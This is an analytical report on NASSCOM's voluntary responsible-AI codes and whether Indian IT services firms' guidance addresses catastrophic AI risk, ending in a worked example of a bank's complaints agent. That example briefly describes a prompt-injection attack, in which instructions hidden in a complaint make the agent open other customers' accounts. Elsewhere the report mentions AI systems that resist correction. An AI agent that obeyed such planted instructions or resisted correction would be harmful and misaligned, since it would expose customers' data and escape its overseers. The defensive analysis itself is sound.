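# Industry self-governance of AI in India: NASSCOM's codes and the IT services firms

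## NASSCOM, the Indian IT services firms and the risks in question

The National Association of Software and Service Companies (NASSCOM) is the trade association for India's software and IT services companies. Since 2022 it has published voluntary codes for responsible AI, the industry's term for practices meant to make AI fair, private, secure, explainable and accountable. The codes are a form of self-governance, in which an industry or firm writes its own rules and applies them without being legally required to. Several of NASSCOM's largest Indian members, including Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and Wipro, sell responsible AI tools and advice to companies around the world.

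The companies that train the most capable AI models have meanwhile come to worry about a different danger. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, might help someone build a mass-casualty weapon or cripple a country's computer networks, or people might lose control of it. The risk of harm on that scale, which may be irreversible, is called catastrophic risk. Do the Indian codes and products address this risk, or do they mainly help clients comply with the law and protect the firms' reputations? The answer depends partly on the wording of the codes and partly on who writes and pays for them.

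### Who belongs, who pays and who leads

NASSCOM dates from 1988. It had a little over 1,400 members when it issued its *Human Resource Policy Manual* (2016) to staff, and more than 3,500 in its annual figures for 2026. Its members are Indian companies, from start-ups to TCS; the Indian arms of foreign companies such as Microsoft and IBM; and "global capability centres", the offices that foreign corporations run in India to do their in-house technology work. In a submission to the US standards agency NIST, NASSCOM (2022) counted "virtually all the major U.S. technology companies" among its members. The association therefore represents a few companies whose parents build frontier models and many more that only use them.

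Fees rise with a member's revenue, and so do votes. NASSCOM's fee scale as it stood in 2024 and the voting weights in NASSCOM's guide to its 2023–25 council elections line up like this:

| Member's annual revenue (rupees) | Annual fee (rupees) | Voting weight |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 million (start-ups) | 10,000 | none |
| 20 to 50 million | 25,000 | 1 |
| 50 to 200 million | 50,000 | 2 |
| 200 to 500 million | 85,000 | 3 |
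| 500 million to 2 billion | 200,000 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 billion | 450,000 | 5 |
| Over 5 billion | 750,000 to 6 million | 6 |

A company in the highest fee band pays 240 times as much as the smallest voting member but has only six times as many votes. A mid-sized firm with revenue just over 5 billion rupees has as many votes as TCS. NASSCOM also receives income from event sponsorship, exhibition stalls, publications, advertising and contributions towards research, some of it from non-members, according to extracts from a tax ruling published by TaxTMI (2020), a tax-law publisher.

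The tax authorities argued in that dispute, and in an earlier one, that NASSCOM should lose its exemption on members' subscriptions because fees and votes were unequal, but they lost. People who pool money for their own benefit do not make a taxable profit out of one another. In *DDIT(E) vs National Association of Software and Services Company* (2019), the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal accepted that NASSCOM fits this description, since its main object is to promote and protect its members' interests. The staff manual adds that the welfare of society should remain "an important objective" while NASSCOM does so, but the exemption rests on its work for the members who fund it.

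Those companies also govern NASSCOM. The election guide describes an Executive Council of 33: twenty elected members (two of them from small Indian firms), eight nominated members, four past chairs and the association's President. A candidate must normally be the head of a member company. The guide reserves no seat for clients, consumer groups or independent experts. NASSCOM (2026) announced that Srikanth Velamakanni, chief executive of the Indian AI company Fractal, succeeded Sindhu Gangadharan, who heads the Indian laboratories of the German software company SAP, as chair in April 2026. Rajesh Nambiar, the President, runs the association from day to day. In the interview behind Rediff's *Nasscom To Focus On AI Integration And Revenue Growth* (2026), Velamakanni said his priorities were to restore the industry's revenue growth and to promote AI in every company. These are unsurprising priorities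 for the chair of a trade association, but they mean that whoever drafts a safety code at NASSCOM answers to people whose main job is to sell more AI.

NASSCOM also set up the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), a not-for-profit industry body on data protection and cyber security. DSCI develops standards and good practice in both fields and presents the industry's views on them to governments and regulators.

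### What NASSCOM can and cannot require

NASSCOM can decide whom to admit and set conditions for council candidates. Its election guide requires candidates to follow a code on matters such as conflicts of interest and bribery. NASSCOM has much less control over how members ordinarily run their businesses. Its 2016 staff manual describes a "desirable code of conduct" for member companies as "self regulatory". The election guide lists "advocacy on ethical conduct" among the council's duties, but advocacy is much weaker than enforcement. The AI codes follow the same pattern. NASSCOM's *Responsible AI Hub*, the website for this work, presents the association's Resource Kit as "self-regulation guidance and tools".

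NASSCOM can nevertheless influence its members by asking. In January 2009 the founder of Satyam Computer Services, then one of India's largest IT firms, admitted to falsifying its accounts. Clients began to reconsider their contracts and staff began to send out CVs, and NASSCOM asked rival firms not to poach either. Its then president, Som Mittal, told Business Standard (*Nasscom requests members not to poach Satyam staff*) that members were keeping to "a self-imposed restraint". *Industry self-regulation for sustaining the commons* (Kallapur, 2024), a business-school teaching case, treats the episode as a rare success for industry self-regulation and credits NASSCOM with something that even the government could not have done. This may slightly overstate NASSCOM's role, because the government also replaced Satyam's board. But rival firms did hold back, against their own short-term interest.

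It probably worked because the firms shared a national reputation. If Satyam had collapsed in the middle of its clients' projects, buyers in New York and London would have hesitated to use Indian suppliers in general, so each rival had its own business to protect. The scandal was also public, the danger was immediate, and the favour NASSCOM asked for was temporary.

It did not become a rule. Governance Now's *Nasscom panel releases corp governance norms for members* (2010) describes the governance norms that followed the scandal as "voluntary recommendations". Outlook Business' *Poaching Row* reports that when two Indian firms accused competitors of poaching employees years later, Nambiar, who then chaired NASSCOM, said that there could be no industry-wide norm against poaching and that companies were free to enforce their own contracts. The Satyam case suggests that members will hold back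 voluntarily when a visible failure threatens them all, but such restraint is harder to expect with catastrophic AI risk, because the worst has not happened and, if it did, buyers might well blame the model's developer before an Indian contractor.

### How an IT services firm earns its money

In a February press release, *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), NASSCOM estimated the industry's revenue for the financial year to March 2026 at $315 billion, up 6.1% on the year before. Exports made up $246 billion, or 78%. IT services brought in $149 billion, engineering and research work $63 billion, business process management (running a client's payroll or call centre, say) $59 billion, and software products only $23 billion. NASSCOM estimated AI revenue at $10–12 billion, less than 4% of the total. These are the association's own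 estimates, made before the year had ended, and they cover hardware and the foreign-owned centres as well as the firms most people think of as Indian IT.

An IT services firm builds, runs and maintains software for other companies under contract. Traditionally it charges for its engineers' hours, a fixed price for a project, or a yearly fee to keep a system running, and it depends on clients renewing their contracts. AI unsettles this arrangement because a client that once paid for a hundred programmers may now want the same work from forty. NASSCOM acknowledges that AI is changing what clients want and how firms charge for it, and has asked the government for a three-year support scheme (Hindustan Times, *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28*, 2026).

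Most AI duties reach an IT services firm through client compliance, the work of meeting the laws, contracts and audit demands that bind the customer. Suppose a European bank hires an Indian firm to build an assistant that drafts replies to loan applicants, using a model from an American developer. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, so it must satisfy its regulators about privacy, records and fair treatment. Its lawyers therefore write a contract that sets out where the data may go, who may see it, how soon the supplier must report a breach, who may audit the work and who pays if something goes wrong. The Indian firm turns these clauses into instructions for its engineers. If they get it wrong, the firm may owe damages and may lose the account.

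The bank will want to know whether the assistant leaks account numbers or turns down applicants unfairly. It is unlikely to ask whether the model could explain how to make a nerve agent, and if it did think of this, it would assume that the American developer had dealt with it. The people such a weapon would hurt are not party to the contract. Duties imposed only through contracts will tend to cover only the harms the parties expect to pay for.

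Customers do not always set the rules. A global capability centre has no outside client, so its rules come from its parent company. A firm also makes its own choices when it sells its own product or uses AI on its own systems. Business Today's *Union Budget 2027* (2026) describes an industry moving from outsourcing towards AI-led products and platforms. If that continues, firms will be responsible for more of these decisions. For now, their incentive to use AI safely comes mostly from customers, and they can also sell safety as a service. In Free Press Journal's *India's Tech Services Sector Set To Benefit From AI Revolution* (2026), NASSCOM counts AI governance among the new opportunities for services firms.

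Indian law contains little that is specific to AI. India has no general AI statute, and the guidelines that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued on 5 November 2025 do not create one. The law firm Khaitan & Co summarises them as a plan to rely on existing legislation, amended where gaps appear, with each sector's regulator taking the lead in its field and companies adopting voluntary measures in proportion to the risk. Firms must still obey the general law, including the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the data protection act of 2023, but the government has for now left considerable room for codes like NASSCOM's to address risks specific to AI.

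### Three kinds of harm

People in the industry use "risk" to mean several things, and a code can cover one thoroughly without addressing another.

The most familiar risk is harm to a client or its customers. In its 2022 submission, NASSCOM cited the 2013 theft of data from the American retailer Target. Hackers stole login credentials from a heating and air-conditioning subcontractor, got into Target's systems and took 40 million card numbers and the personal details of 70 million customers. No AI was involved, but the hackers got in through a supplier, and IT services firms have far deeper access to their clients' systems than a heating contractor does.

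Satyam suffered harm to its reputation. Its clients' software kept working on the day of the confession, but the clients lost confidence in the company, and that alone was enough to put its contracts in doubt.

An example of a catastrophic risk is an AI model that guides a person with little scientific training through making and releasing a pathogen that spreads between people. The victims would have no relationship with anyone who built, sold or paid for the system, and no contract could fully compensate them.

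The Target theft was serious but not a catastrophe in this sense, because banks can replace card numbers and a company can compensate its customers. The boundary is not always this clear. NASSCOM's submission also mentions NotPetya, a 2017 malware attack that crippled the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and several other multinationals at once. Those companies recovered, but a similar attack on hospitals and power grids in many countries, run by AI agents (systems that act through software tools with little step-by-step human instruction), might belong in the third category. Ordinary precautions can help against catastrophic harm too. A bank that limits what an AI agent can access, purely to protect its own accounts, also removes one path by which a much larger attack could spread. But this benefit is accidental, and does not replace a code that addresses the larger danger directly.

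### Five questions for a code

Almost any code on responsible AI contains the words "safe" and "risk", so their presence is weak evidence that a text addresses catastrophic risk. The answers to five narrower questions are better evidence.

1. Does the text name dangerous capabilities or severe outcomes? "Help with biological weapons" would count. "Harm to society" is too loose, because nobody could check a system against it.
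2. Does it require tests for them? A thorough test for bias or privacy is worth having but does not count here. Red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses, counts if the testers must look for the named dangers.
3. Does it set a point at which work stops? Frontier developers speak of a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. A deployer's version could be a test result that keeps a system from going live.
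4. Does it give someone authority to stop? That means an identifiable person or committee with the power to overrule colleagues who would lose the sale.
5. Does it require outside reporting or checking? A regulator or an independent auditor would qualify. A report to the client is only half an answer, since the client usually wants the project to go ahead too.

A code could fail on all five questions and still do good. For example, a rule that keeps a lender's software from rejecting applicants because of their caste protects people. It is fair to object that the questions suit companies that train models. A firm in Pune that connects another company's model to an insurer's claims system can hardly run a laboratory study of whether the model helps with pathogens. But it could ask the developer for the results of such a study and refuse a model that had none, and the last three questions apply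 to deployers almost unchanged. NASSCOM's members also include the Indian arms of companies that train frontier models, so a code addressed to the whole membership applies to them too.

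## The Responsible AI Resource Kit and the generative AI guidelines

NASSCOM launched its Responsible AI Resource Kit in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Kit is a free set of tools and advice for companies in any sector. Gupta, in *Industry body Nasscom launches responsible AI hub and resource kit*, names five partners: Microsoft, TCS, IBM Research, Deloitte and Fractal. OpenGov Asia lists the Kit's nine principles: inclusivity and non-discrimination, reliability and safety, privacy, security, transparency, explainability, accountability, the protection of "positive human values", and compliance. Abhishek Singh, the government official who launched the Kit, said the biggest challenge in India was aligning business interests with the principles.

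The Resource Kit's two main parts are on INDIAai, the AI portal that NASSCOM set up with the IT ministry. One is a governance framework for managers, which includes NASSCOM's *Risk Identification and Assessment Tool*. The other is NASSCOM's *Responsible AI Architect's Guide*, which explains to engineers how to design, test and release a system.

The guide credits thirty contributors. Seven worked for NASSCOM, seven for Microsoft, six for Deloitte, five for IBM, three for Fractal and two for TCS. None came from a university, a regulator or a campaign group. The guide recommends software from Microsoft and IBM. Its case study on an American employer worried about biased hiring says "The answer was IBM Watson". Much of the recommended software is free and open source, and the companies' researchers knew the subject well, but the companies that helped define good practice also had products and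 services to sell to anyone who wanted to follow it.

Two of Fractal's contributors explained their motives to INDIAai. Sagar Shah expected the United States and other countries to introduce AI bills within months and wanted Indian developers to be ready for them. The contributors also warned that companies might be "wiped out" if they failed at responsible AI or adopted it wrongly.

### How a firm scores a risk

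A manager using the risk tool starts with a library of 43 risks in eleven categories, including biased data, vague vendor contracts, and inequality caused by automation. The manager picks the risks that apply to the project and gives each one two scores, both out of five.

A likelihood mark of 1 ("rare") means a probability of 1% to 20%, a mark of 2 means 21% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means 81% to 99%. The manager also marks the possible damage to revenue, gross margin, recurring contract income, growth, regulatory compliance, brand and information security, and uses the highest of these seven marks as the impact mark. Each firm defines its own scales for the seven areas.

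Likelihood multiplied by impact gives the risk score. In the tool's example, 15 or more is high, 10 to 14 is medium, and anything lower is low and gets the lowest priority. If an AI project comes out as high-risk, the firm should discard it "and/or" monitor it closely. Some invented cases show how this works:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of a middling loss | 5 | 3 | 15 | High |
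| 90% chance of a small loss | 5 | 2 | 10 | Medium |
| 30% chance of the worst loss on the scale | 2 | 5 | 10 | Medium |
| 15% chance of the worst loss on the scale | 1 | 5 | 5 | Low |

A 15% chance of disaster therefore gets less attention than a small loss that will almost certainly happen. A risk with the maximum impact needs a probability above 40% to reach the high band. An insurer also multiplies probability by loss, but the insurer's losses can be any size, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a billion rupees counts as a million. The tool's scale counts the worst outcome as only five times as bad as the mildest, and gives a 1% chance of it the same score as a 20% chance. The method therefore understates catastrophic risks, which are improbable in any one project but enormous if they happen.

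NASSCOM presents the cut-offs as an illustration, and a cautious firm could lower them. The manager also rates each risk for velocity (how quickly the harm would follow the event) and for the firm's vulnerability to it. These ratings appear as bubbles on a chart, where someone could notice a fast-moving disaster, but they do not change the score.

The tool measures impact almost entirely as damage to the firm, a deeper problem that lower cut-offs would not fix. Only one of the seven measures, information security, mentions anyone else, and it concerns customers' information and assets. A death would count only through the fines, lost sales and bad press that followed. If a model helped a stranger make a weapon and nobody traced this back to the firm, the event would rate as having little or no impact.

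Many entries in the library emphasize risks to the business. One warns that indifference to AI's effects on society can erode consumer trust. Another warns of reputational and financial losses if no internal body controls malicious use. The entry on "loss of human oversight" attributes it to poor training and documentation for staff, and does not cover systems that resist correction. The entries on inequality and unfair exclusion from services are exceptions, since they describe harm to the public without mentioning harm to the business.

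### From design to release

The architect's guide covers each stage of a project, and one of its main examples is a model that helps a bank decide on loans. The team first writes down the model's purpose, whom it might harm and how badly. At this stage, the guide focuses on privacy and unfair treatment, such as a lending model biased against women or a voice assistant that works poorly for people with certain accents. The team then records where its data came from, agrees on measures of fairness and privacy with lawyers and social scientists, and builds a dashboard that shows an alert when the model breaks a regulatory requirement.

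Before release, the team tests whether the model does its job, treats groups fairly and withstands attack. The guide's fairness test takes little extra work because the team reruns its existing accuracy tests using only minority applicants and checks whether the results get worse. For security, a red team attacks the system while a blue team defends it. The attackers may try to fool the model, corrupt its training data, copy it or extract private information from it. These are all attacks on the model itself, and the guide contains no test of how someone could use the model to harm other people. It comes closest in a case study of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post hate speech within a day of its release in 2016.

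The team then works through a ten-point checklist, mostly about capacity, speed and maintenance. The guide uses the word "catastrophic" only here, where NASSCOM advises firms to think through catastrophic scenarios in advance to minimize downtime. After a phased release, the team monitors the system for changes in its data and fairness, and the firm, a regulator or an outside auditor may check the results.

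None of these steps is a formal sign-off. Product managers make sure the test plan covers responsible AI, and senior leaders help design the dashboards, but the guide does not specify who approves the release or can refuse it. The risk tool leaves the choice to "management".

The guide accepts that an early assessment may lead a company to defer deployment or hold back certain features. Its example is facial recognition. It cites racial and gender bias, intrusion into privacy and the threat of mass surveillance to democratic freedom, and concludes that companies were right to defer deployment and work with governments on regulation. This is the closest the Kit comes to treating a danger to society as a reason to stop.

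A case study later in the same guide shows how a company might apply the idea to itself. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Fractal worked with a drone manufacturer on a system that monitored video feeds for people standing too close together and alerted the authorities. Fractal blurred the people on screen, encrypted their identities, gave the keys only to authorised officials and logged each use. These precautions were sensible, but Fractal itself judged that the project was good for society and passed "the newspaper test", and the guide includes no outside opinion.

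### The guidelines of June 2023

By the following summer, generative AI had made the Kit's examples of loan models and hiring filters seem rather dated. NASSCOM issued guidelines for generative AI on 5 June 2023, according to MediaNama's *NASSCOM issues guidelines on research, development and use of Generative AI* (2023). They cover AI that creates text, images, audio or video. According to Frontline, an Indian news magazine, they apply to organisations of any size in any country and are not an operational manual.

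TimesTech's *nasscom Releases Responsible AI Guidelines for Generative AI* describes a wider drafting process than the Kit's, one that consulted academics and civil society as well as the industry. NASSCOM's leaders then included the head of Microsoft's Indian arm, who was its chair, and Velamakanni, who headed its AI advisory group. They presented the guidelines as the industry's own. Debjani Ghosh, then NASSCOM's president, said she was proud that "fierce competitors" had worked on them together.

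The guidelines assign separate duties to researchers, developers and users. Fox Mandal's *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines For Generative AI*, a law firm's summary, says that researchers must follow privacy norms and tell the public about their projects. A Business Standard editorial adds that these disclosures should cover a project's values, goals, methods, training data and tools, and that NASSCOM wants findings published openly wherever possible. Users have the lightest duties, which are to obey the terms of service, respect other people's rights and not spread disinformation.

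Developers have the most responsibilities under the guidelines. They should assess risks and maintain internal oversight for as long as a system is in use, follow data protection and intellectual property rules when collecting training data, and consider the environment and human well-being. They should also be able to explain a system's outputs and give people a way to complain and get redress.

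TimesTech reports that the guidelines also call for safety testing "in regulated environments". India had no AI law, so it is unclear who would have regulated such an environment, and the published accounts do not list specific dangers for testers to look for.

The disclosure rule has two exceptions. Developers should publish their sources of data and algorithms and other technical details, but only "non-proprietary" ones, and a company can call a great deal proprietary. They may also withhold information to protect public safety, though GKToday's *Nasscom's Guidelines for Responsible AI Use* says they must be able to show that disclosure would compromise public safety. This second exception is relevant to catastrophic risk because it covers technical information that may be too dangerous to release, but it does not stop anyone from building or selling the system.

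### What became of the extinction warning

MediaNama pointed out that a week before the guidelines appeared, leading AI researchers and company heads had signed a statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Business Standard editorial mentioned experts who thought AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. NASSCOM was aware of such warnings. The guidelines' references include the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

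Haswani's *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines for Responsible Generative AI Practices* lists seven harms identified in the guidelines: misinformation, infringement of intellectual property, violation of data privacy, bias, "large-scale disruption of life and livelihood", environmental degradation and malicious cyberattacks. The published accounts of the guidelines don't mention extinction, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI or any call for a pause.

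Large-scale disruption could include a catastrophe, but the other references suggest that NASSCOM mainly meant jobs, since they include a Goldman Sachs study of AI's economic effects and an article on ten occupations that ChatGPT might replace. On cyberattacks, NASSCOM cited a report by the security company Check Point on criminals who had started to use ChatGPT. NASSCOM therefore listed the pause letter in its references and kept the letter's general call for caution, but left out the dangers that had prompted it.

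In June 2023 experts disagreed sharply about the risk of human extinction from AI, while fraud, plagiarism and leaks of private data were already happening, and readers may ignore a code they find far-fetched. These are reasons not to endorse a forecast of extinction, but the guidelines could still have asked developers whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon.

### The five questions

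| Question | Resource Kit (2022) | Generative AI guidelines (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name dangerous capabilities or severe outcomes? | No | Partly: cyberattacks and large-scale disruption |
| Does it require tests for them? | No: tests cover function, fairness and security | No: safety testing in general terms |
| Does it set a point at which work stops? | Partly: a high score may lead a firm to discard a project | None reported |
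| Does it give someone authority to stop? | No: left to management | No: internal oversight, with no reported veto |
| Does it require outside reporting or checking? | No: outside audits are optional | Partly: public disclosure, with exceptions |

Some of these answers are debatable. "Malicious cyberattacks" is more useful than "harm to society" because a team could test whether a model can write malware, but the phrase covers a stolen password as well as a failed power grid. The Kit's high-risk score is a threshold that a firm could use to end a project. However, the "and/or" wording equally allows the firm to continue the project and monitor it closely, and a rare catastrophe would probably not reach the threshold anyway.

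The gaps in the Kit are understandable, because it was written for companies that used AI to sort loan applications, before most of them had seen a general-purpose model. The gaps are harder to excuse in the 2023 guidelines, which directly address researchers and developers of any size, anywhere. A company training a frontier model falls within their scope, and it could follow every reported duty without testing whether the model was dangerous in this sense.

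### Adoption and revision

NASSCOM wrote the risk tool so that firms could assess themselves "independently", and neither text appears to have come with a list of signatories, a duty to report to NASSCOM or a penalty for ignoring the advice. Even the public disclosures in the 2023 guidelines are voluntary, though the Business Standard editorial says they "should be mandatory".

MediaNama wondered how companies would implement the guidelines, "if at all". In Frontline, Anivar Aravind, a technologist in Bengaluru, called them a good step but wanted more attention to how companies deploy AI, given India's limited data and the greater potential for bias. Alkesh Kumar Sharma, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, praised the industry for acting early and urged it to move on to adoption. In July 2023 NASSCOM's head of public policy told Sourabh Lele of Business Standard that firms were coming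 forward to understand the guidelines, though this does not show that they were following them. NASSCOM's *The State of Responsible AI in India 2023*, a survey of businesses, based its nine self-assessment questions on the two texts.

NASSCOM called the Kit an "evolving reference" at its launch and planned future editions of the guidelines, but there is no sign of a second edition of either. NASSCOM's Responsible AI Hub still describes the Kit as "recently launched". The association has instead added new documents, beginning in November 2024 with Shekhar and Mithal's *The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India*. A month later the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that NASSCOM and the industry were working on voluntary guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI.

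## The Developer's Playbook and a worked example

The Playbook is the most detailed of NASSCOM's AI codes and appears to be the first to mention weapons of mass destruction. NASSCOM produced it with the law firm Anand and Anand and launched it at a conference in New Delhi in November 2024. Shekhar, of NASSCOM, and Mithal, of the law firm, led the drafting. They thank 59 reviewers, a far more varied group than the company employees who wrote the architect's guide. Three reviewers came from TCS and one from Infosys, but the list also includes several academics, a psychiatrist and a researcher from the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group. In its launch statement, NASSCOM (2024) described the review as rigorous and the result as balanced. None of the reviewers' job titles relates to biological or chemical security, which may help explain why the advice on weapons is so brief.

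### Three guides, four stages

The Playbook consists of three guides, one for each type of AI. A discriminative model sorts things or predicts outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default. A generative model produces text, images, audio or video. An application is software that uses one or both kinds of model to do a job.

Each guide follows a project through the same four stages: conception; the collection, processing and use of data; design, development and testing; and deployment, monitoring and maintenance. It lists risks for each stage and "risk mitigation prompts" for each risk. These prompts are instructions to the developer, not text to type into a chatbot. In the data stage, for example, one risk is a data security breach. Its prompts are to check the company's security measures, ask experts whether those measures would count as reasonable safeguards, and find out whether the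 law requires the company to notify the authorities and the people affected. Many entries also link to tools or further reading, often from Microsoft, IBM, Meta or NASSCOM itself.

The three guides share most of their wording. The discriminative and application guides each list fourteen risks, while the generative guide lists twelve. It omits unexplainable outputs and uninterpretable models, perhaps because no one could reliably explain or interpret large language models in 2024. In the other two guides, these risks come with a prompt to have a human ready to take over in high-risk settings, which the generative guide also omits. It adds advice on labelling AI-generated material and deciding which uses to prohibit.

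The Playbook's glossary defines a developer as a "natural person", the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company. Anyone who handles data, fine-tunes a model, writes the software or monitors the finished system qualifies. A junior engineer at an IT services firm is therefore a developer, but could hardly draft the client's contract or decide to shut down the client's system. The Playbook often advises developers to consult experts inside or outside the company, but does not identify anyone who must act on the experts' recommendations.

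### What the 64 prompts cover

The generative guide contains 64 prompts: seven at conception, 27 on data, 17 on design and testing, and 13 on deployment. This total counts each separate instruction once and leaves out sub-points, links to further reading and stand-alone reminders to consult experts. Splitting or merging some of the longer items would change the total slightly but hardly affect the proportions.

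The table groups the prompts by the harm named in the heading above them. A prompt that might help against several harms counts only once.

| Harm, according to the risk heading | Risks | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of data privacy law | 1 | 15 |
| Uncontrolled release, or misuse by third parties | 2 | 13 |
| Unauthorised use of other people's data, models or code | 3 | 12 |
| Data breaches and weak security | 2 | 12 |
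| Unsuitable models, unclear responsibilities and poor documentation | 3 | 9 |
| Biased, dangerous or illegal outputs | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 64 |

Privacy law and permission to use someone else's property account for 27 of the 64 prompts, or 42%. The privacy prompts are also the most specific. They cover what a consent notice should contain, what to do when someone withdraws consent, and when the company should erase the data. They are specific largely because the data protection act of 2023 sets out detailed duties that the Developer's Playbook could turn into instructions. India had no comparable law on dangerous AI capabilities. According to its preface, the Playbook draws its risks from existing frameworks and regulation and includes those most relevant to commercial AI in India.

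The number of prompts is a crude measure of priority, since one working kill switch could matter more than fifteen items on consent. Sorting by heading also hides around a dozen useful prompts on security, release and misuse that could help contain almost any severe harm. But only one of the 64 names a catastrophic danger. A second, on releasing a model in phases, refers to "large-scale harms" without specifying any.

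### The prompts that bear on severe harm

Under the prompt that names the danger, developers should make sure that their training data contain no information related to developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons "or other dangerous materials or agents". The same sentence covers child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

Filtering data is a sensible precaution, because it is hard to trick a model into repeating something it never learned. However, the Developer's Playbook does not explain where weapons information ends and ordinary chemistry or microbiology begins. A pharmacology textbook, for example, contains a good deal about poisons. The Playbook also suggests no method for finding dangerous material among billions of documents, and no test of the finished model to check that the filter worked. Even with filtering, a capable model might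 work out the missing steps from general science or find them with a search engine.

The sentence also appears word for word in the guide to discriminative models, where it makes less sense because a loan-scoring model can't produce instructions for making a nerve agent. A firm that took the prompt literally also could not build a model that detects weapons recipes, since such a model usually needs examples to learn from.

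For red teaming, the Playbook advises developers to look for vulnerabilities "from a security and ethical standpoint", which could include almost anything. It doesn't specify who should do the testing, how long they should spend or what result should prevent a release. Its only example of an unintended harm, in the neighbouring prompt on stress tests, is unfair treatment of certain groups. The developer should document the results for internal risk assessors "and/or" external auditors, so an internal review is enough. The recommended tools are better than the prompt. They include Meta's CyberSecEval, which can test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but the Playbook recommends it for measuring resistance to hostile inputs.

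The advice on human control is unusually strong for NASSCOM. The Developer's Playbook says developers should preserve the ability to exercise "ultimate human control" through circuit breakers, kill switches or something equivalent. Its glossary defines none of these terms. On a stock exchange, a circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices fall too far, whereas a person has to operate a kill switch. A company would need to decide which it wanted, what should trigger it, who could use it without the sales department's approval, and how often to test it. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it cannot switch off copies that others run.

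The advice on phased release is worded most weakly, since developers need only "consider" giving a small group access first. It suggests no size for the group and sets no test to pass before more users are admitted. The generative guide advises developers to assess and document whether rollback, a return to an earlier version, is feasible. The discriminative guide adds that they should roll back when necessary. Both include rollback as an option in a disaster recovery plan, but neither indicates what should trigger the plan.

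The Developer's Playbook also recommends "mechanisms for incident reporting", but does not define an incident, set a deadline or name a recipient. Developers may have to report a data breach to the authorities if the law requires it, but they need only circulate reports of unintended or malicious use "within the company".

The Playbook makes real progress on only the first of the five questions for a code, because it names weapons. It has no required test for dangerous capabilities, no test result that would stop work, no person with a veto and no compulsory outside check. By November 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published frameworks with capability thresholds that the Playbook could have drawn on. Its references include these companies' usage policies for customers but not the frameworks.

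### The limits in the preface

The Playbook demands little of developers. Its preface describes it as a voluntary framework for commercial AI in India and says developers should not interpret any of its prompts "in an absolute or rigid manner". Some flexibility is reasonable in a text that covers both a crop-disease app and a large language model, but the advice to consider the context applies equally to the prompts on weapons and local languages. Abhishek Singh, the official who had launched the Resource Kit, wrote in the foreword that voluntary commitment would prepare the industry for "evolving regulations". NASSCOM did not set up a register of companies that follow the Playbook. The launch programme, *The Playbook in Practice* (2024), included a session in which two start-up leaders who had reviewed the text were to explain how their teams applied it.

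The preface also rules out using the Playbook as an "accountability framework" for dividing safety duties among companies. This is a serious gap for IT services firms, which nearly always work with someone else's model on someone else's systems. The model's developer may assume that the services firm will test the final product, while the firm assumes that the developer has already tested the model. The guides advise companies to settle their roles in contracts but leave the terms to them.

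The Developer's Playbook also accepts that some prompts may not apply to everyone. Developers of open-source models may be unable to monitor what people do with them after release, and developers of models with many possible uses may be unable to foresee every use. Both points are true, and both are good reasons to test such models more thoroughly before release, when the developer can still hold them back. The Playbook does not draw this conclusion. The most capable models are general-purpose, so the companies with the strongest case for an exemption from the later checks include those whose models could do the most damage.

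### A bank's complaints agent

Suppose an IT services firm in Hyderabad builds an AI agent to handle complaints about card payments for an Indian bank. The firm takes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 200,000 old complaints. The agent reads each new complaint, looks up the customer's transactions, and either refunds up to 5,000 rupees or passes the case to a member of staff.

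The project has three flaws that the firm doesn't know about. Some of the old complaints contain account numbers, which the model could memorise and repeat to strangers. A cleverly worded complaint can make the agent open other customers' accounts. And the original model is very good at breaking into computer systems, an ability that neither the firm nor the bank needs. The firm needs the generative guide because it is fine-tuning a model, and the application guide because it is building a product.

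*Conception.* The application guide advises the firm to choose a model after examining the available information on its training data, limitations and evaluation results. If the original developer tested the model's hacking ability and published the result, a careful engineer could notice it here. The Playbook is most likely to catch the dangerous capability at this stage, but that depends on the developer's honesty and on the engineer knowing what to look for. No prompt advises the firm to reject a model without such results.

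The firm must also check that the product is fit for its purpose. In practice this means checking whether the model can do enough, although the problem with this model is that it can do too much. A smaller model might answer complaints just as well and be useless to a hacker. When the firm lists the people the agent will directly affect, it will think of the bank's customers and staff, but not of a hospital that someone might attack with the same model.

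The Playbook is most useful on data. The firm handles personal data on the bank's behalf, so the prompts lead it to check that a contract covers the work and that the bank had a lawful basis for using the complaints in this way. They also recommend collecting no more data than necessary and anonymising it. An engineer who followed this advice would remove the account numbers before training, which would largely fix the first flaw.

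The weapons prompt is much less useful. The firm searches 200,000 complaints about card payments, finds nothing about nerve agents and ends the check there. But the original model learned from another company's data, which that company may never have published.

*Design and testing.* The firm should confirm that the original developer protected the model against known attacks, then attack the application itself. A competent red team would probably try hiding instructions in a complaint, since this trick was already well known in 2024 and appears in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks that the Playbook recommends. The team therefore has a good chance of finding the second flaw.

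The guides are less helpful on how to fix it. The most reliable remedy is for the bank's own systems to let the agent see only the account of the customer who complained, whatever the model tries to do. None of the guides' prompts covers what access a piece of software should have. The internal permissions they mention are the approvals an engineer needs before using a dataset or a coding tool. The word "agents" appears only in connection with dangerous materials.

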